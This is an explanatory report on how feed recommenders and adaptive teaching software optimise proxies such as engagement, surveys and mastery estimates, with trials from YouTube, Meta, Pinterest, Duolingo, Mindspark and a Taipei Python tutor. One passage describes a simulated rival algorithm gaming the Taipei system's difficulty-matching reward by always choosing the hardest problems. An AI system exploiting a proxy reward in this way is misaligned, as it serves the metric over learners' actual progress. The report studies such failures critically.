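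Retraining is therefore a plausible part of the explanation, but the researchers inferred it from changes in the feed and did not observe it inside the software. They also did not measure whether users slept less, enjoyed the app more, or regretted staying up. The reminders may have helped a few people. Among users who had not used the app late at night in the week before the experiment, late-night use was about 2% lower in the treatment group, though this result was only marginally significant.

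A platform could make the same mistake with education. If it boosted Spanish lessons by a charming teacher and a learner watched one to the end, engagement-based software might treat that as a sign that she liked him and start recommending his comedy sketches. To serve her goal, the platform would have to change how it interprets her response as well as what it boosts.

### From views to satisfaction surveys

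Platforms began adding other signals long before this experiment. In an account of its own history, YouTube says views immediately fell by 20% when it added watch time to its recommendations in 2012. It told creators it was optimising for how a video contributed to a longer session on the site, which is still engagement, measured over a longer period.

In the historical account, a developer who had spent more than a decade building YouTube's recommender admits that watch time has limits too. He sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language on YouTube. The company therefore asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the rating is four or five. It predicts the ratings other viewers would give, and tests those predictions against survey answers held back for the purpose. A spokeswoman told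 Fortune (2019) that in 2016 the company had changed its recommendation algorithm to "focus on satisfaction".

YouTube doesn't always recommend the videos that satisfy people most. It may recommend a video claiming that the Earth is flat less often, even if someone gives it five stars in a survey. Human evaluators judge whether a sample of videos is authoritative or misleading, and software uses their judgements to rate the rest. These quality ratings can override both engagement and survey responses.

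In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) found that surveys about individual items were common. Their review grew out of a workshop with 18 participants, including people from seven large platforms, five of which already used such surveys. Platforms' predictions of survey answers were often rough. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so its predictions explained only about 4% of the variation.

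The wording of a question can matter as much as the model. Participants said that "worth your time" was a low bar, because most people chose four or five on a five-point scale. YouTube tried a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with three grades of good in between. A company can also choose a question that supports a decision it already wants to make. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

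Platforms can also let people adjust the feed themselves, but on most platforms only a few percent of users do. In an internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to turn the feature on, while 35% left it on when it was the default. A platform that put a "my goals" page in its settings menu would probably reach very few learners.

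When people do give feedback, it can contradict their clicks. After adding "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons to Facebook in 2022, Meta found that people sometimes liked a post and then asked to see fewer posts like it.

### What Facebook's 2018 change did for users

With its "meaningful social interactions" score, described in the first section, Facebook tried to choose a better objective without asking users about each post. Internal company documents summarised by Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the score did little for the average user. In a 2018 test, the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. If the two groups were equally large, the survey would probably have detected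 a change of about 0.02 standard deviations.

According to a 2019 document, the change had little or no measurable effect on whether people found the feed relevant or felt it showed them people important to them. The second result matters most because the stated purpose of the change was to show people more from friends and family.

These tests compared users of the same platform, so they would miss anything that changed for everyone, such as publishers adapting their posts to the new score. They still give designers reason not to assume that a comment is more meaningful than a click. By 2021, Facebook had stopped ranking political posts higher for being likely to draw comments or shares.

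### What platforms aim for now

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Facebook now asks users in randomly chosen sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" People answer on a scale from one to five, and a small model uses the main recommender's existing predictions to estimate how everyone else would answer. Videos with high estimates move up slightly, and videos with low ones move down.

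The new model was right about 71.5% of the answers, compared with 59.5% for the old rule. Meta also reports how many of the videos each method selected were real matches, and how many real matches it found. Together, these figures imply that about 39% of videos counted as matches. Always guessing "no" would therefore have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than Meta's old rule.

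In a test with more than ten million users, the new model raised the number of high survey ratings by 5.4% and cut low ones by 6.84%, while total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta says every deployed use of the model also improved retention. *Retentive Relevance* (2025), a paper about another survey-based signal, reports that using the signal on a social media platform also increased engagement and retention, and reduced exposure to low-quality material.

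These surveys give platforms better evidence of people's tastes, but not of their goals. A woman who watches celebrity gossip every night could truthfully say it matches her interests perfectly, even if she would rather spend the time learning Spanish. Surveys also haven't replaced engagement everywhere at Meta. *Facebook Video AI system* still describes a feed ordered by which videos a person is most likely to engage with, while *Facebook Reels AI system* refers to predicted relevance and value.

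YouTube describes a broader aim, telling creators that its system tries to maximise "long-term viewer satisfaction". In a September 2026 interview, covered in PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*, Todd Beaupré of YouTube said the company judges long-term value by whether people return and feel that YouTube delivered. He added that no single measure is enough and that the weight given to each varies by person, device and moment. For example, watch time may matter more on a television, while likes may matter more on a phone, where they take less effort.

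### Pinterest's longer-term rewards

Pinterest, where people browse and save images of things such as recipes and home designs, has published one of the most detailed recent accounts. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) wanted to increase retention, but it is hard to train a ranking model on return visits because they come late and depend on many things. So they looked for behaviour within a visit that predicted whether people would come back.

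One study looked at people who had used Pinterest on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them became regular users, defined as being active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. Saving images and following one image to another predicted this change, while glancing at many different subjects predicted the opposite after controlling for how much people had seen. The predictive model was only moderately accurate. Given one person who became a regular user and one who didn't, it would correctly identify which was which 65% to 70% of the time.

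Wang and colleagues used these findings to add three rewards to the ranking score. The first favours images that lead to further saves, downloads or screenshots later in the visit. The second lowers the score of images that people are likely to open and abandon almost immediately. The third favours images that engage people outside their established interests.

The reward for deeper visits increased "successful sessions" by 0.36%, time spent by 0.10% and weekly active users by about 0.1%. The first version of the penalty for abandoned images seemed to work on the home feed, but longer measurement showed that less frequent users were becoming less active and less likely to return. These users decide more quickly whether an image is useful, so the team cut the threshold for them from one second to half a second. The revised version increased successful sessions by 0.16% and time spent by 0.35%.

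The team counts a session as successful if the user does at least one thing from a list that includes saving, searching and opening an image. This is far from measuring whether the session served the user's goal, since someone who saves 40 kitchen designs has had a successful session even if they never buy anything for their kitchen. The reward for new interests comes closer to people's purposes, but the software counts an interest as new when an image differs enough from what the person has engaged with before, whether or not they have started a project.

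Pinterest also treats a quick return as a good sign. Sessions longer than five minutes led to another visit about two hours sooner than shorter sessions did. But a quick return can reflect either moreishness or usefulness. The model by Agarwal and colleagues is designed to separate the two, while Pinterest's measures are not.

### When quality pays

Companies have a good commercial reason to start with engagement. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users feeds in roughly date order in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% and 10% respectively over three months. But Cunningham and colleagues also found cases where giving up some engagement paid off later:

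| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube added watch time to its click-based ranking | Clicks fell | Retention rose |
| YouTube recommended tabloid-style videos less | Watch time fell 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time was higher than without the change after three months |
| Facebook removed some quality signals for a random group | Impressions rose about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity was lower after two years |

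A small improvement in retention can make up for lost viewing. Suppose a quality signal cuts each user's viewing by 1% but reduces the share of users who leave each month from 3% to 2.8%. Total viewing would be higher than without the signal after about five months, and 1.5% higher after a year. According to Cunningham and colleagues, companies usually test a feature for only a week or two before deciding whether to launch it, so they could easily reject this signal.

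Quality can also benefit a platform without affecting retention, because it may reassure advertisers, regulators, app stores and the press. YouTube says that many advertisers refuse to appear beside borderline videos, so it loses revenue when people watch them.

A company's interests can still differ from its users'. Better recommendations earn it more money when bad ones drive people away, but a learner may stay with a course that teaches her very little because she enjoys it or wants to protect her streak. Suppose two courses each cost $10 a month, and one teaches her enough Spanish in six months while the other takes 18. The faster course earns $60 from her and the slower one $180. To earn as much, the faster course would have to attract two more learners like her, perhaps through her recommendation.

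A general platform may have less to lose from her success. Once she speaks Spanish, YouTube can recommend Spanish films and football commentary, and she may watch more than before. Its interests conflict with hers more clearly when she would do better to practise with a neighbour.

### What companies leave unpublished

The published tests are probably a favourable sample, because companies have little reason to describe changes that raised profits and made users less satisfied. Pinterest's account of its failed first launch is unusual, but even that paper reports only statistically significant results. Meta doesn't give the length of its test, margins of error or a definition of "total user engagement". Much of what outsiders know about Facebook's earlier tests comes from leaked documents.

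Researchers who work with a company may also be unable to publish basic details. The Chinese platform did not tell Luo and colleagues how large the bonus was, and confidentiality prevented them from publishing summary statistics for some variables, so readers know that late-night use rose by 14.75% but not by how many minutes. PPC Land notes that a YouTube employee interviewed Beaupré, who gave no outcome for an experiment that stopped recommending a video to someone after eight attempts.

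Cunningham and colleagues found no clear public evidence in 2024 that using survey answers in ranking improved retention, although several platforms had told them privately that some survey predictions correlated with it. Meta and *Retentive Relevance* have since published such evidence, but only for outcomes the companies already wanted. Neither reports whether users reached their own goals, which a company cannot report unless it asks about those goals.

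Joint studies could fill part of this gap. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes one in which academics, nonprofit groups and Meta employees changed volunteers' Facebook feeds to respond to their feedback over several months. A similar collaboration could support the trial with Spanish learners proposed in the previous section.

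## How a teaching system chooses the next exercise

Teaching software can target people much as a feed does, but it predicts whether a learner can answer the questions in a Spanish lesson rather than whether she will open it.

### Estimating what a learner knows

The standard method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, comes from Corbett and Anderson (1994), in *Knowledge tracing*. It treats a subject as a set of skills, such as forming the Spanish past tense, and assumes that a learner either knows a skill or doesn't. The software can't observe which is true, so it keeps a probability, K, that she knows the skill and revises it after every answer. It needs three other numbers:

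- **Slip (S)** is the chance that she answers wrongly although she knows the skill.
- **Guess (G)** is the chance that she answers correctly although she doesn't.
- **Learning rate (T)** is the chance that she learns the skill from one exercise, if she didn't know it before.

The software first uses her answer as evidence:

After a correct answer: P = K(1 − S) / [K(1 − S) + (1 − K)G]

After a wrong answer: P = KS / [KS + (1 − K)(1 − G)]

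It then allows for what she may have learned from the exercise:

New K = P + (1 − P)T

Suppose K is 0.40, S is 0.10, G is 0.20 and T is 0.15. Out of 100 learners like her, 40 know the past tense, and 36 of them answer correctly. Of the 60 who don't know it, 12 guess correctly. Learners who know the past tense therefore give 36 of the 48 correct answers, so a correct answer raises the estimate to 0.75. The learning step then raises it to about 0.79. Only 4 of the 52 wrong answers come from learners who know the past tense, so a wrong answer lowers the estimate to about 0.08, and the learning step then raises it to about 0.22.

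The order of her answers matters too. Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?* that a simple success rate can't distinguish someone who alternates between right and wrong answers from someone who gets three wrong and then three right. With the numbers above, the first learner finishes at 0.44 (starting with a right answer) and the second at 0.97.

The version of the method that *Estimating abilities with an Elo-informed growth model* (2024) describes is also crude because it uses the same chances of slipping, guessing and learning for everyone. An expert who makes careless mistakes may therefore get more practice than she needs.

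### When to stop practising

The software also uses the estimate to decide when to stop giving exercises on a skill. Many systems count a skill as mastered when K reaches 0.95, then move the learner on. In the example, two correct answers in a row are enough, since the second raises K from 0.79 to just over 0.95. If she starts with a wrong answer, she needs three correct ones after it.

A higher threshold requires more practice, and Zhang and colleagues cite research in which as much as 58% of practice could be unnecessary. A lower one may leave people unprepared for the next topic. To study this trade-off, Zhang and colleagues analysed records from 543 users of Rori, a maths tutor that works through WhatsApp in seven African countries. Students who finished a lesson with an estimate of at least 0.98 got 83% of the next lesson's questions right, compared with 69% for those who finished between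 0.95 and 0.98. After adjustment for differences between students and problems, the gap shrank to about four percentage points.

That is some support for a stricter threshold, which in the example would require one more correct answer from her. But Rori gave students ten questions per lesson and did not make anyone do more, so the study can't show that extra practice caused the better results.

### When to review

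*Sparse Binary Representation Learning for Knowledge Tracing* (2025) notes that standard knowledge tracing assumes a learner never loses a skill she has mastered. Some versions, including the one in *StanBKT* (2026), add a chance of forgetting. Vocabulary apps often use a different model, because they must estimate how quickly the learner is forgetting a word as well as whether she once knew it.

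Settles and Meeder (2016), in *A Trainable Spaced Repetition Model for Language Learning*, describe the model they built for Duolingo, a language-learning app. It starts from the forgetting curve:

p = 2^(−Δ/h)

Here p is the chance that the learner recalls a word, Δ is the time since she last practised it, and h is the half-life of her memory of it. If h is four days, her chance of recalling the word is 84% after one day, 50% after four and 25% after eight. People generally remember more from reviews spread over time than from the same amount of cramming, and the gaps between reviews can lengthen as the memory gets stronger.

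An older flashcard method, the Leitner system, doubles the gap between reviews after each success and halves it after each failure. A gap of one day would grow to eight days after three successes, then drop to four after a mistake. Settles and Meeder instead estimated the size of these adjustments from Duolingo's records of how often each student had seen a word and got it right or wrong. One version of their model also gave each word its own difficulty.

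The new model's predictions of recall were off by about 13 percentage points on average, compared with 24 for the Leitner system. But they were much less useful for ranking words, which an app has to do to decide which ones to review. Given one word a student had remembered and one she had forgotten, the model gave the remembered word the higher chance of recall only about 54% of the time, slightly less often than the Leitner system did and barely more often than random guessing would. This is partly because students recalled 86% of words, which left little variation to predict.

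Duolingo then tested the model against the Leitner system in a six-week experiment with almost a million students. The share who practised one day and again the next was 7.3% lower with the model than with the Leitner system. Settles and Meeder took this as a good sign, because many students had said they practised "just to keep the tree gold", meaning to keep the app's skill icons at full strength. Students later complained that some words faded on screen however often they practised them. The company tried removing the separate difficulty for each word, and the share of students returning the next day rose by 12%.

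The company therefore counted a fall in practice as a success in one test and a rise in activity as a success in the other. Both interpretations may be right, but neither test measured whether students remembered more words. If the company chooses which version to keep by how many users come back, a model trained to predict memory can still end up optimised for bringing users back.

*Large-scale randomized experiments reveals that machine learning-based instruction helps people memorize more* (Upadhyay, Lancashire and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in which learners chose when to study and an algorithm chose the questions for some of them. After controlling for how long and how often people studied, the researchers found that this group remembered the material about 69% longer.

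### The system in Taipei's schools

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate system that taught Python programming in ten Taipei high schools in 2025. Students could ask a chatbot for help and resubmit their code until it worked. That made right and wrong answers almost useless as evidence, because first attempts usually failed over small errors and everyone had to succeed before moving on.

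The system instead estimates how many serious attempts a student needs to solve a standard problem. A language model reads the successive versions of her code and ignores changes that only fix typing errors or spacing. Three hidden numbers describe the student: her starting level, her ceiling and her learning speed. Because fewer attempts mean greater skill, the ceiling is the lowest number of attempts she could eventually reach. After each problem, the expected number changes as follows:

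New E = c + (E − c) × e^(−v(1.2 + d))

E is the number of attempts she currently needs, c is her ceiling, v is her learning speed, and d is the problem's difficulty, from 0 for easy to 3 for very hard. Suppose she starts at five attempts, could get down to one, and has a learning speed of 0.2. An easy problem lowers E to 4.1, while a very hard one lowers it to 2.7. The designers built into the formula their assumption that harder problems teach more.

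The system estimates the hidden numbers with a particle filter, which keeps a collection of possible student profiles, called particles, and gives more weight to those that fit what the student does. Suppose there are only two profiles, a fast learner with a speed of 0.5 and a slow one with a speed of 0.1, and they begin with equal weight. In both profiles, the student needs five attempts at first and could get down to one. If the student solves an easy problem in two serious attempts, the weight on the fast profile rises from 50% to about 63%. If she takes eight, it falls to about 17%.

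Students' conversations with the chatbot help set the weights at the start of each module. Asking what a line of code does counts as better evidence of learning than asking for the answer. In the researchers' tests, given a fast and a slow learner, the system picked out the fast one 64% of the time. Adding measures based on conversations and code edits raised this to 72%.

The system then simulates 50 possible sequences of ten problems for each of the four difficulty levels, with each sequence beginning at that level. It picks the level with the best average result, gives the student one problem, updates its estimates and runs the simulations again.

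The "best" result is the one that most closely matches a schedule the designers set by hand. They wanted easy problems until a student had covered 40% of the distance to her ceiling, then medium ones until 60%, hard ones until 80% and very hard ones after that. The system earns one point for a problem at the intended level and loses a quarter point for each level it is off. Chung and colleagues chose this reward, which does not include the exam score, because they thought problems of suitable difficulty would keep students engaged and help them learn.

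A weakness of this proxy appeared in a simulation, where a rival algorithm trained on the same reward learned to choose the hardest level every time. The formulas suggest this happened because the model assumes that very hard problems would soon make a student good enough to need them. For the student above, 15 such problems in a row would earn 13.75 of the 15 available points. A real beginner might give up before improving that much. The researchers added a larger penalty for starting with problems that are too hard.

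### A tutor and a feed compared

| | Engagement-based feed | Knowledge tracing | Duolingo's review model | Taipei system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it estimates | Chance of a click, like or reply | Chance that she knows a skill | Chance that she recalls a word | Starting level, ceiling and speed |
| Main evidence | Past reactions | Right and wrong answers | Answers and time since practice | Serious attempts and chatbot use |
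| How it chooses | Highest weighted score | Skills not yet mastered | Words most likely to have faded | Closest match to planned difficulty |
| When it stops | When she leaves | Usually at 95% | Words keep coming back | After a quota, usually 15 problems a module |

The tutors and the feed estimate different things, as well as rewarding different things. This supports Lerman's point that changing the objective may not be enough if the signals stay the same. Before a feed could use knowledge tracing, someone would have to write questions that reveal what its users know.

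Learning suits this approach partly because people can test the result outside the system, whereas it is much harder to test whether an evening of videos was well spent. The Taipei students took a written exam without devices, and outside graders marked it. Students with personalised sequences scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than those with a fixed sequence. The software had not been optimising the exam score, so the exam was a more independent check than another practice score would have been.

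Designers can also use mastery as a natural point to end the task, but not all of them do. The Taipei system required a fixed amount of homework, so a student who understood a module after six problems still had to do the rest.

### Where the proxy can still fail

Practice scores can overstate how much people remember. If a learner masters a word and her memory of it has a half-life of eight days, she has only about a 7% chance of recalling it after 30 days without review, but a course that counts words mastered would still include it. Help during practice can also inflate scores, so an exam taken without a chatbot is a better test of learning than homework done with one.

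An outside exam is a less independent test of learning if the practice exercises imitate it. The Taipei team used a language model to write practice problems from course materials and past exams, and teaching assistants checked them. Both groups used the same problems, so this doesn't bias the comparison between them. But a high score may partly reflect familiarity with the style of question, and a student who did well might still struggle to write a program of her own.

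An app that rewarded correct answers would tend to favour easy questions, which make a learner feel successful but teach her little. Difficult questions take longer, so an app shouldn't always choose those either. Eglington and Pavlik (2020), in *Optimizing practice scheduling requires quantitative tracking of individual item performance*, argue that schedules should take account of time as well as memory. In their experiments, people recalled up to 40% more items when a model scheduled practice this way. If relearning a forgotten word takes 20 seconds and refreshing a half-remembered one takes five, an app may help a learner more by having her review words before she forgets them completely.

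Some goals have no exam, such as learning enough Spanish to joke with a grandmother or to enjoy a poem the learner can't yet appreciate. A vocabulary score would measure part of what the learner needs, but an app that focused only on raising that score might neglect listening, humour and the confidence to speak.

The Taipei system did not ask students for their own goals either. In a survey, about 38% said they mainly wanted skills for the age of AI, while about 31% said they were there because of a school or graduation requirement. The software adapted the difficulty to each student, but the curriculum set the same goal for everyone. The system's three hidden numbers could not represent a student's wish to write a game, or the fact that she no longer wanted to learn Python.

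## Trials of personalised learning

Software can estimate accurately what a learner knows and still teach her no more than a textbook would. To test whether it teaches more, researchers compare learners who use it with a control group, and what they can conclude depends on what the control group gets. If one group gets a personalised app after school and the other gets nothing, the first group may do better because of the personalisation, the app's lessons or the extra hours of study. If both groups get the same lessons and the software personalises the order for only one group, any difference in learning comes from the order.

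How researchers define success also matters. Some trials measure whether people learned more, while others measure only whether they used the software more.

| Trial | Treatment group | Comparison group | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freadom, India | Stories matched to each child's tastes, in one section of an app | Stories that editors chose for each grade | Use |
| Python course, Taipei | Exercises at a difficulty chosen for each student | The same course with exercises in a fixed order | Learning |
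| Mindspark, first trial | Lessons at each pupil's level, after school | Ordinary schooling | Learning |
| Mindspark, Rajasthan | Lessons at each pupil's level, in place of some classes | Ordinary schooling | Learning |
| School maths, Turkey | A chatbot during practice, with or without safeguards | Textbook and notes | Practice scores, then an unaided exam |
| Duolingo reminders | Messages chosen by a new algorithm | Messages chosen by an already strong method | Return visits |

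### Stories that children want to read

Freadom is an app that helps Indian children aged 3 to 12 learn to read English. It offers short illustrated stories, usually with a quiz, and its editors used to pick the stories for everyone in a grade. In *Personalized Recommendations in EdTech*, Agrawal, Athey and colleagues (2022) replaced the editors' choices in one section of the app with personalised ones for a random group of children. Much like a film recommender, the software used children's past responses to predict which stories each child would engage with. It was designed to match stories to children's tastes, not to their reading ability.

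Over two weeks, engagement in the personalised section was 60% higher than in the comparison group, and engagement across the whole app was 14% higher. The whole-app figure matters more, because children could have read more in the personalised section and less in the others. It is also less certain, with a margin of error from almost zero to about 28%.

"Engagement" here is a score that gives a child 1 point for finishing a story, 0.5 for starting one and 0.3 for opening its description. A child who opened four descriptions and read nothing would score 1.2, more than a child who finished one story. But browsing doesn't explain the whole result, because children with personalised stories also finished 19% more stories across the app and spent 20% more time reading.

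Children with unusual tastes gained the most, which makes sense because editors choose stories for typical children. The trial included only children who had already interacted with at least 60 stories, because the software needed a long history to make good predictions. So the results don't cover children who tried a few stories and gave up.

The comparison was a good test of personalisation because both groups used the same app with the same layout. But Agrawal and colleagues did not measure learning and could not tell what the children would otherwise have done with the time. Stones2Milestones, the company that makes Freadom, assumes that children who read more of its stories will learn more. That is plausible because practice helps with reading, but a child who reads 19% more stories may be choosing ones she finds easy.

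Agrawal, Athey and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Algorithmic Personalization*, followed the system for five months after the company introduced it. They report that the original trial had 7,750 students. To estimate the later effects, they compared children just above the threshold for receiving personalised stories with children just below it, who should have been similar in other respects. For children who began receiving personalised stories during this period, the estimated effect was 2.5 times the trial's. This is unusual, since educational programmes often work less well when they expand, but the estimate applies to children near the threshold, so part of the difference could come from comparing different children.

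Most of the gains also came in users' first weeks. As children used up the stories that suited them best, the predicted quality of the remaining matches fell sharply. If a girl loves dinosaurs and the app has 12 dinosaur stories, the software can't recommend a thirteenth. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the supply of stories limits the benefit more than the quality of the algorithm does. For a goal that takes years, such as reading fluently in a second language, an effect that fades within weeks may contribute little unless the company keeps writing good stories.

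### The same chatbot with different exercises

The Taipei trial also isolated the effect of personalisation, but it measured learning. Chung and colleagues gave all students the same video lessons, bank of Python problems and chatbot. They randomly assigned each student to the adaptive system or to a fixed sequence that went from easy to hard within each module, as courses usually do.

The adaptive group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the final exam, or about 3.5 points out of 100, than the comparison group, which averaged about 32. Given the margin of error, the true effect could be as small as about 0.02 standard deviations or as large as 0.28, nearly twice the estimate. Chung and colleagues describe the gain as worth up to six to nine months of schooling, assuming that students in high-performing countries usually gain 0.20 to 0.30 standard deviations a year. That rate doesn't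 come from Python courses, so the conversion gives little idea of how long a student would need to learn this much Python.

The result covers 770 of the 1,047 students who enrolled. Chung and colleagues excluded 94 students who did not take the exam and 29 whom staff had flagged for cheating. Those 29 were all in one classroom and were flagged after a misunderstanding about the exam rules. The researchers had planned both exclusions before the trial. They also excluded 154 final-year students, but they do not say they planned this one in advance.

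Chung and colleagues sensibly left out the final-year students, who took a faster course and, because of technical delays, had the adaptive system switched off for about the first half of it. When these students were included, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.12 and was no longer significant at the usual 5% level. The estimate with them is a better guide to what happens when a school system tries to introduce such software and some of it arrives late, while the higher estimate without them better describes what the software does when it works. The exclusions probably did not favour either group, because they removed about 26% of students from each.

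The groups also differed in their stated motives. About 44% of the adaptive group said they mainly wanted skills for the age of AI, compared with 32% of the fixed group. The difference may be due to chance, or using the software may have caused some of it, since students answered the survey after the first module. Adjusting for their answers barely changes the main result.

Beginners gained 0.22 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. The difference between the two groups narrowly misses statistical significance, so this pattern is plausible but not firmly established.

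Earlier trials of adaptive teaching systems are a reason for caution. Chung and colleagues list 31 earlier results, of which 14 were positive, 12 showed no significant effect, and five were mixed or positive only in some conditions. They note that many of the successful trials combined the software with extra training for teachers or used a weak comparison, such as exercises in random order. Software can beat a random order much more easily than a sequence designed by a good teacher.

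### What "engagement" explained in Taipei

Chung and colleagues think the adaptive system worked by making students more engaged, which they measured as total time on the platform and total attempts at problems. Neither measure is much like a social media platform's count of return visits. Students were working towards a certificate they could use in college applications, so they already had a strong reason to come back. The two groups completed almost the same number of problems, and most students did no more than the homework required. The adaptive group put more time and more attempts into each problem.

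To test this explanation, the researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate step. They first estimated how much the adaptive system increased engagement. They then estimated how much higher more engaged students scored on the exam than less engaged students in the same group, after allowing for differences such as earlier grades. Multiplying the two estimates gives the "indirect effect", and the rest of the treatment's effect is the "direct effect".

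In one version of the analysis, the adaptive group made about 77 more attempts per student over the course, or roughly half an attempt per required problem. Each extra attempt was associated with an exam score about 0.002 standard deviations higher. Multiplying 77 by 0.002 gives about 0.15, which accounts for the whole effect of the trial. The main analysis, which used a different method, gave an indirect effect of about 0.19 through time and 0.15 through attempts, with almost no direct effect in either case. These two figures can't be added because they overlap: someone who makes more attempts also spends more time.

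This evidence is weaker than the exam result because the researchers randomised which exercises students received, but not how much effort they made. Suppose the adaptive system gave students problems that took longer, and that conscientious students both spend longer on their homework and do better in exams. The analysis would show that the system increased time spent and that more time went with higher scores. Multiplying these two estimates would produce a sizeable indirect effect even if the extra time taught students nothing.

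Chung and colleagues say that their mediation estimates may not be causal. They calculated that the indirect effect would disappear if the unmeasured causes of engagement and those of exam scores had a correlation of about 0.3. They consider this correlation moderate, but conscientiousness could plausibly account for a good part of it.

Problem difficulty may also matter. The adaptive group got harder problems on average, and harder problems take more attempts according to the system's own model, so some of the "engagement" may just be the work that harder problems require. Chung and colleagues argue against this using a pilot study in which difficulty was random. Among its 28 students with usable data, those with harder problems did not score significantly higher. But the estimate was positive and very uncertain, so a substantial benefit from difficulty is still possible.

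A better test would also randomise effort, for example by asking some students to spend an extra 20 minutes on each assignment. Until someone runs one, the trial provides stronger evidence that adaptive exercises improved exam scores than evidence for any explanation of the improvement.

### Mindspark after school and in school

Mindspark is Indian teaching software that finds each pupil's level in mathematics and Hindi and gives lessons to match. In its first trial, 314 pupils received it at after-school centres. After four and a half months, they were 0.37 standard deviations ahead of the comparison group in mathematics and 0.23 ahead in Hindi. These are very large effects, but the pupils had volunteered and the centres existed to deliver the software. The sessions also came on top of the normal school day, so the trial could not separate the effect of personalisation from that of extra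 teaching time.

Muralidharan and Singh (2025), in *Adapting for scale*, tested a version of Mindspark that ordinary state schools could run. They compared 40 schools in Rajasthan that used the software with 40 that didn't, and about 6,500 pupils received it. The Mindspark schools replaced between a quarter and a half of their mathematics and Hindi lessons with sessions in a computer room, so pupils got no extra teaching time. Some pupils had to share a computer. After 18 months, pupils in the Mindspark schools were 0.22 standard deviations ahead in mathematics and 0.20 ahead in Hindi. Their progress was roughly 50% greater than the comparison group's in mathematics and two-thirds greater in Hindi.

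The effects were smaller than in the first trial and took four times as long to appear, but the results are more useful to a government deciding what to buy. Muralidharan and Singh estimate that the school version produced twice as much learning per dollar. They also cite several programmes elsewhere that replaced lessons with software and either had no effect or did harm, so computers alone probably don't explain the gains.

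Personalisation probably helped because pupils in the same class were at very different levels. The average eighth-grade pupil was doing mathematics at a fourth-grade level, and some were at a second-grade level. Many of them would not be able to follow a lesson taught from the eighth-grade textbook. Consistent with this explanation, weaker pupils improved mainly on easy questions and stronger pupils on hard ones. But the schools also received computers, new lessons and a computer-room assistant, so the trial measured the combined effect of these and personalisation.

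Mindspark did not improve results on the schools' own exams. Those exams tested grade-level material, while the software often taught material from several years earlier. It also took time that teachers would have spent on the exam syllabus. Choosing the right level for a pupil doesn't settle which goal the lessons should serve. An eighth-grader who finally understands fractions has learned something valuable, but the software may not have helped her if her goal was to pass this year's exam.

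Muralidharan and Singh also found that pupils gained in proportion to the time they spent on the platform. In the third year, each computer-room assistant had to cover three or four schools instead of one. Pupils used the software less and appeared to gain less, but an hour of use was still associated with about as much learning as before. Pupils who use the software more may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that time caused the gains. It does suggest that a school could use time on this platform as a rough check on whether the programme is working, as Muralidharan and Singh recommend.

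### Better practice and worse exams

Time on a platform would be a poor measure of learning if the software did the pupil's work. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. In each session, students practised mathematics they had already covered in class, then took an exam without help. While practising, one group could use GPT Base, a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another could use GPT Tutor, which gave hints rather than answers and drew on advice from teachers. A third had only their textbook and notes.

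Compared with the third group, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower on the exam. Students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher in practice and about the same on the exam. For illustration, suppose the students without a chatbot had averaged 30 out of 100 on both:

| Group | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 30 | 30 |
| GPT Base | 44 | 25 |
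| GPT Tutor | 68 | 30 |

A company that had only the practice scores would conclude that both chatbots were excellent and that GPT Base was far better than a textbook. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that students who used AI were also too optimistic about how much they had learned, so asking them whether the chatbot had helped would not have exposed the problem.

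Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT Base as a "crutch", relying on it to solve the problems without learning the mathematics well enough to manage alone. The sessions covered about 15% of the curriculum in three grades, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. The evidence is strong for those sessions, but it doesn't show what would happen over several years, when students might learn to use the tool better or come to depend on it more.

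GPT Tutor's safeguards prevented most of the harm, but they did not make the chatbot better than a textbook. In the Taipei trial, the choice of exercises improved scores. That trial doesn't show whether such a chatbot helps, because both groups had one with similar safeguards.

### Duolingo's streaks and reminders

Duolingo's users, unlike school pupils, can leave whenever they like, so it relies heavily on streaks and daily reminders to bring them back. *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications* (Yancey and Settles, 2020) describes software that chooses which reminder to send each learner. A "bandit" algorithm tries different options, records which ones work best, and gradually favours those. Duolingo's version also accounts for messages that lose their effect with repetition and messages that suit only certain situations.

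When the company tested the software against an already strong method, the number of people using the app each day rose by 0.5%, or about 500 more for every 100,000, and the retention of new users rose by 2%. This is a worthwhile gain for a large company, but both figures measure return visits rather than whether anyone learned more Spanish.

In a summary of the paper, the designer andymakes gives two examples of targeted messages. One is for people who are about to lose a streak, and the other is for people who have told Duolingo they are preparing for a trip abroad. The second message uses a goal the learner has stated. But if the software scores both messages by whether people respond, it will favour whichever gets more of them to open the app. The learner's trip then helps determine the content of the reminder, but the system still isn't optimised to prepare the learner for it.

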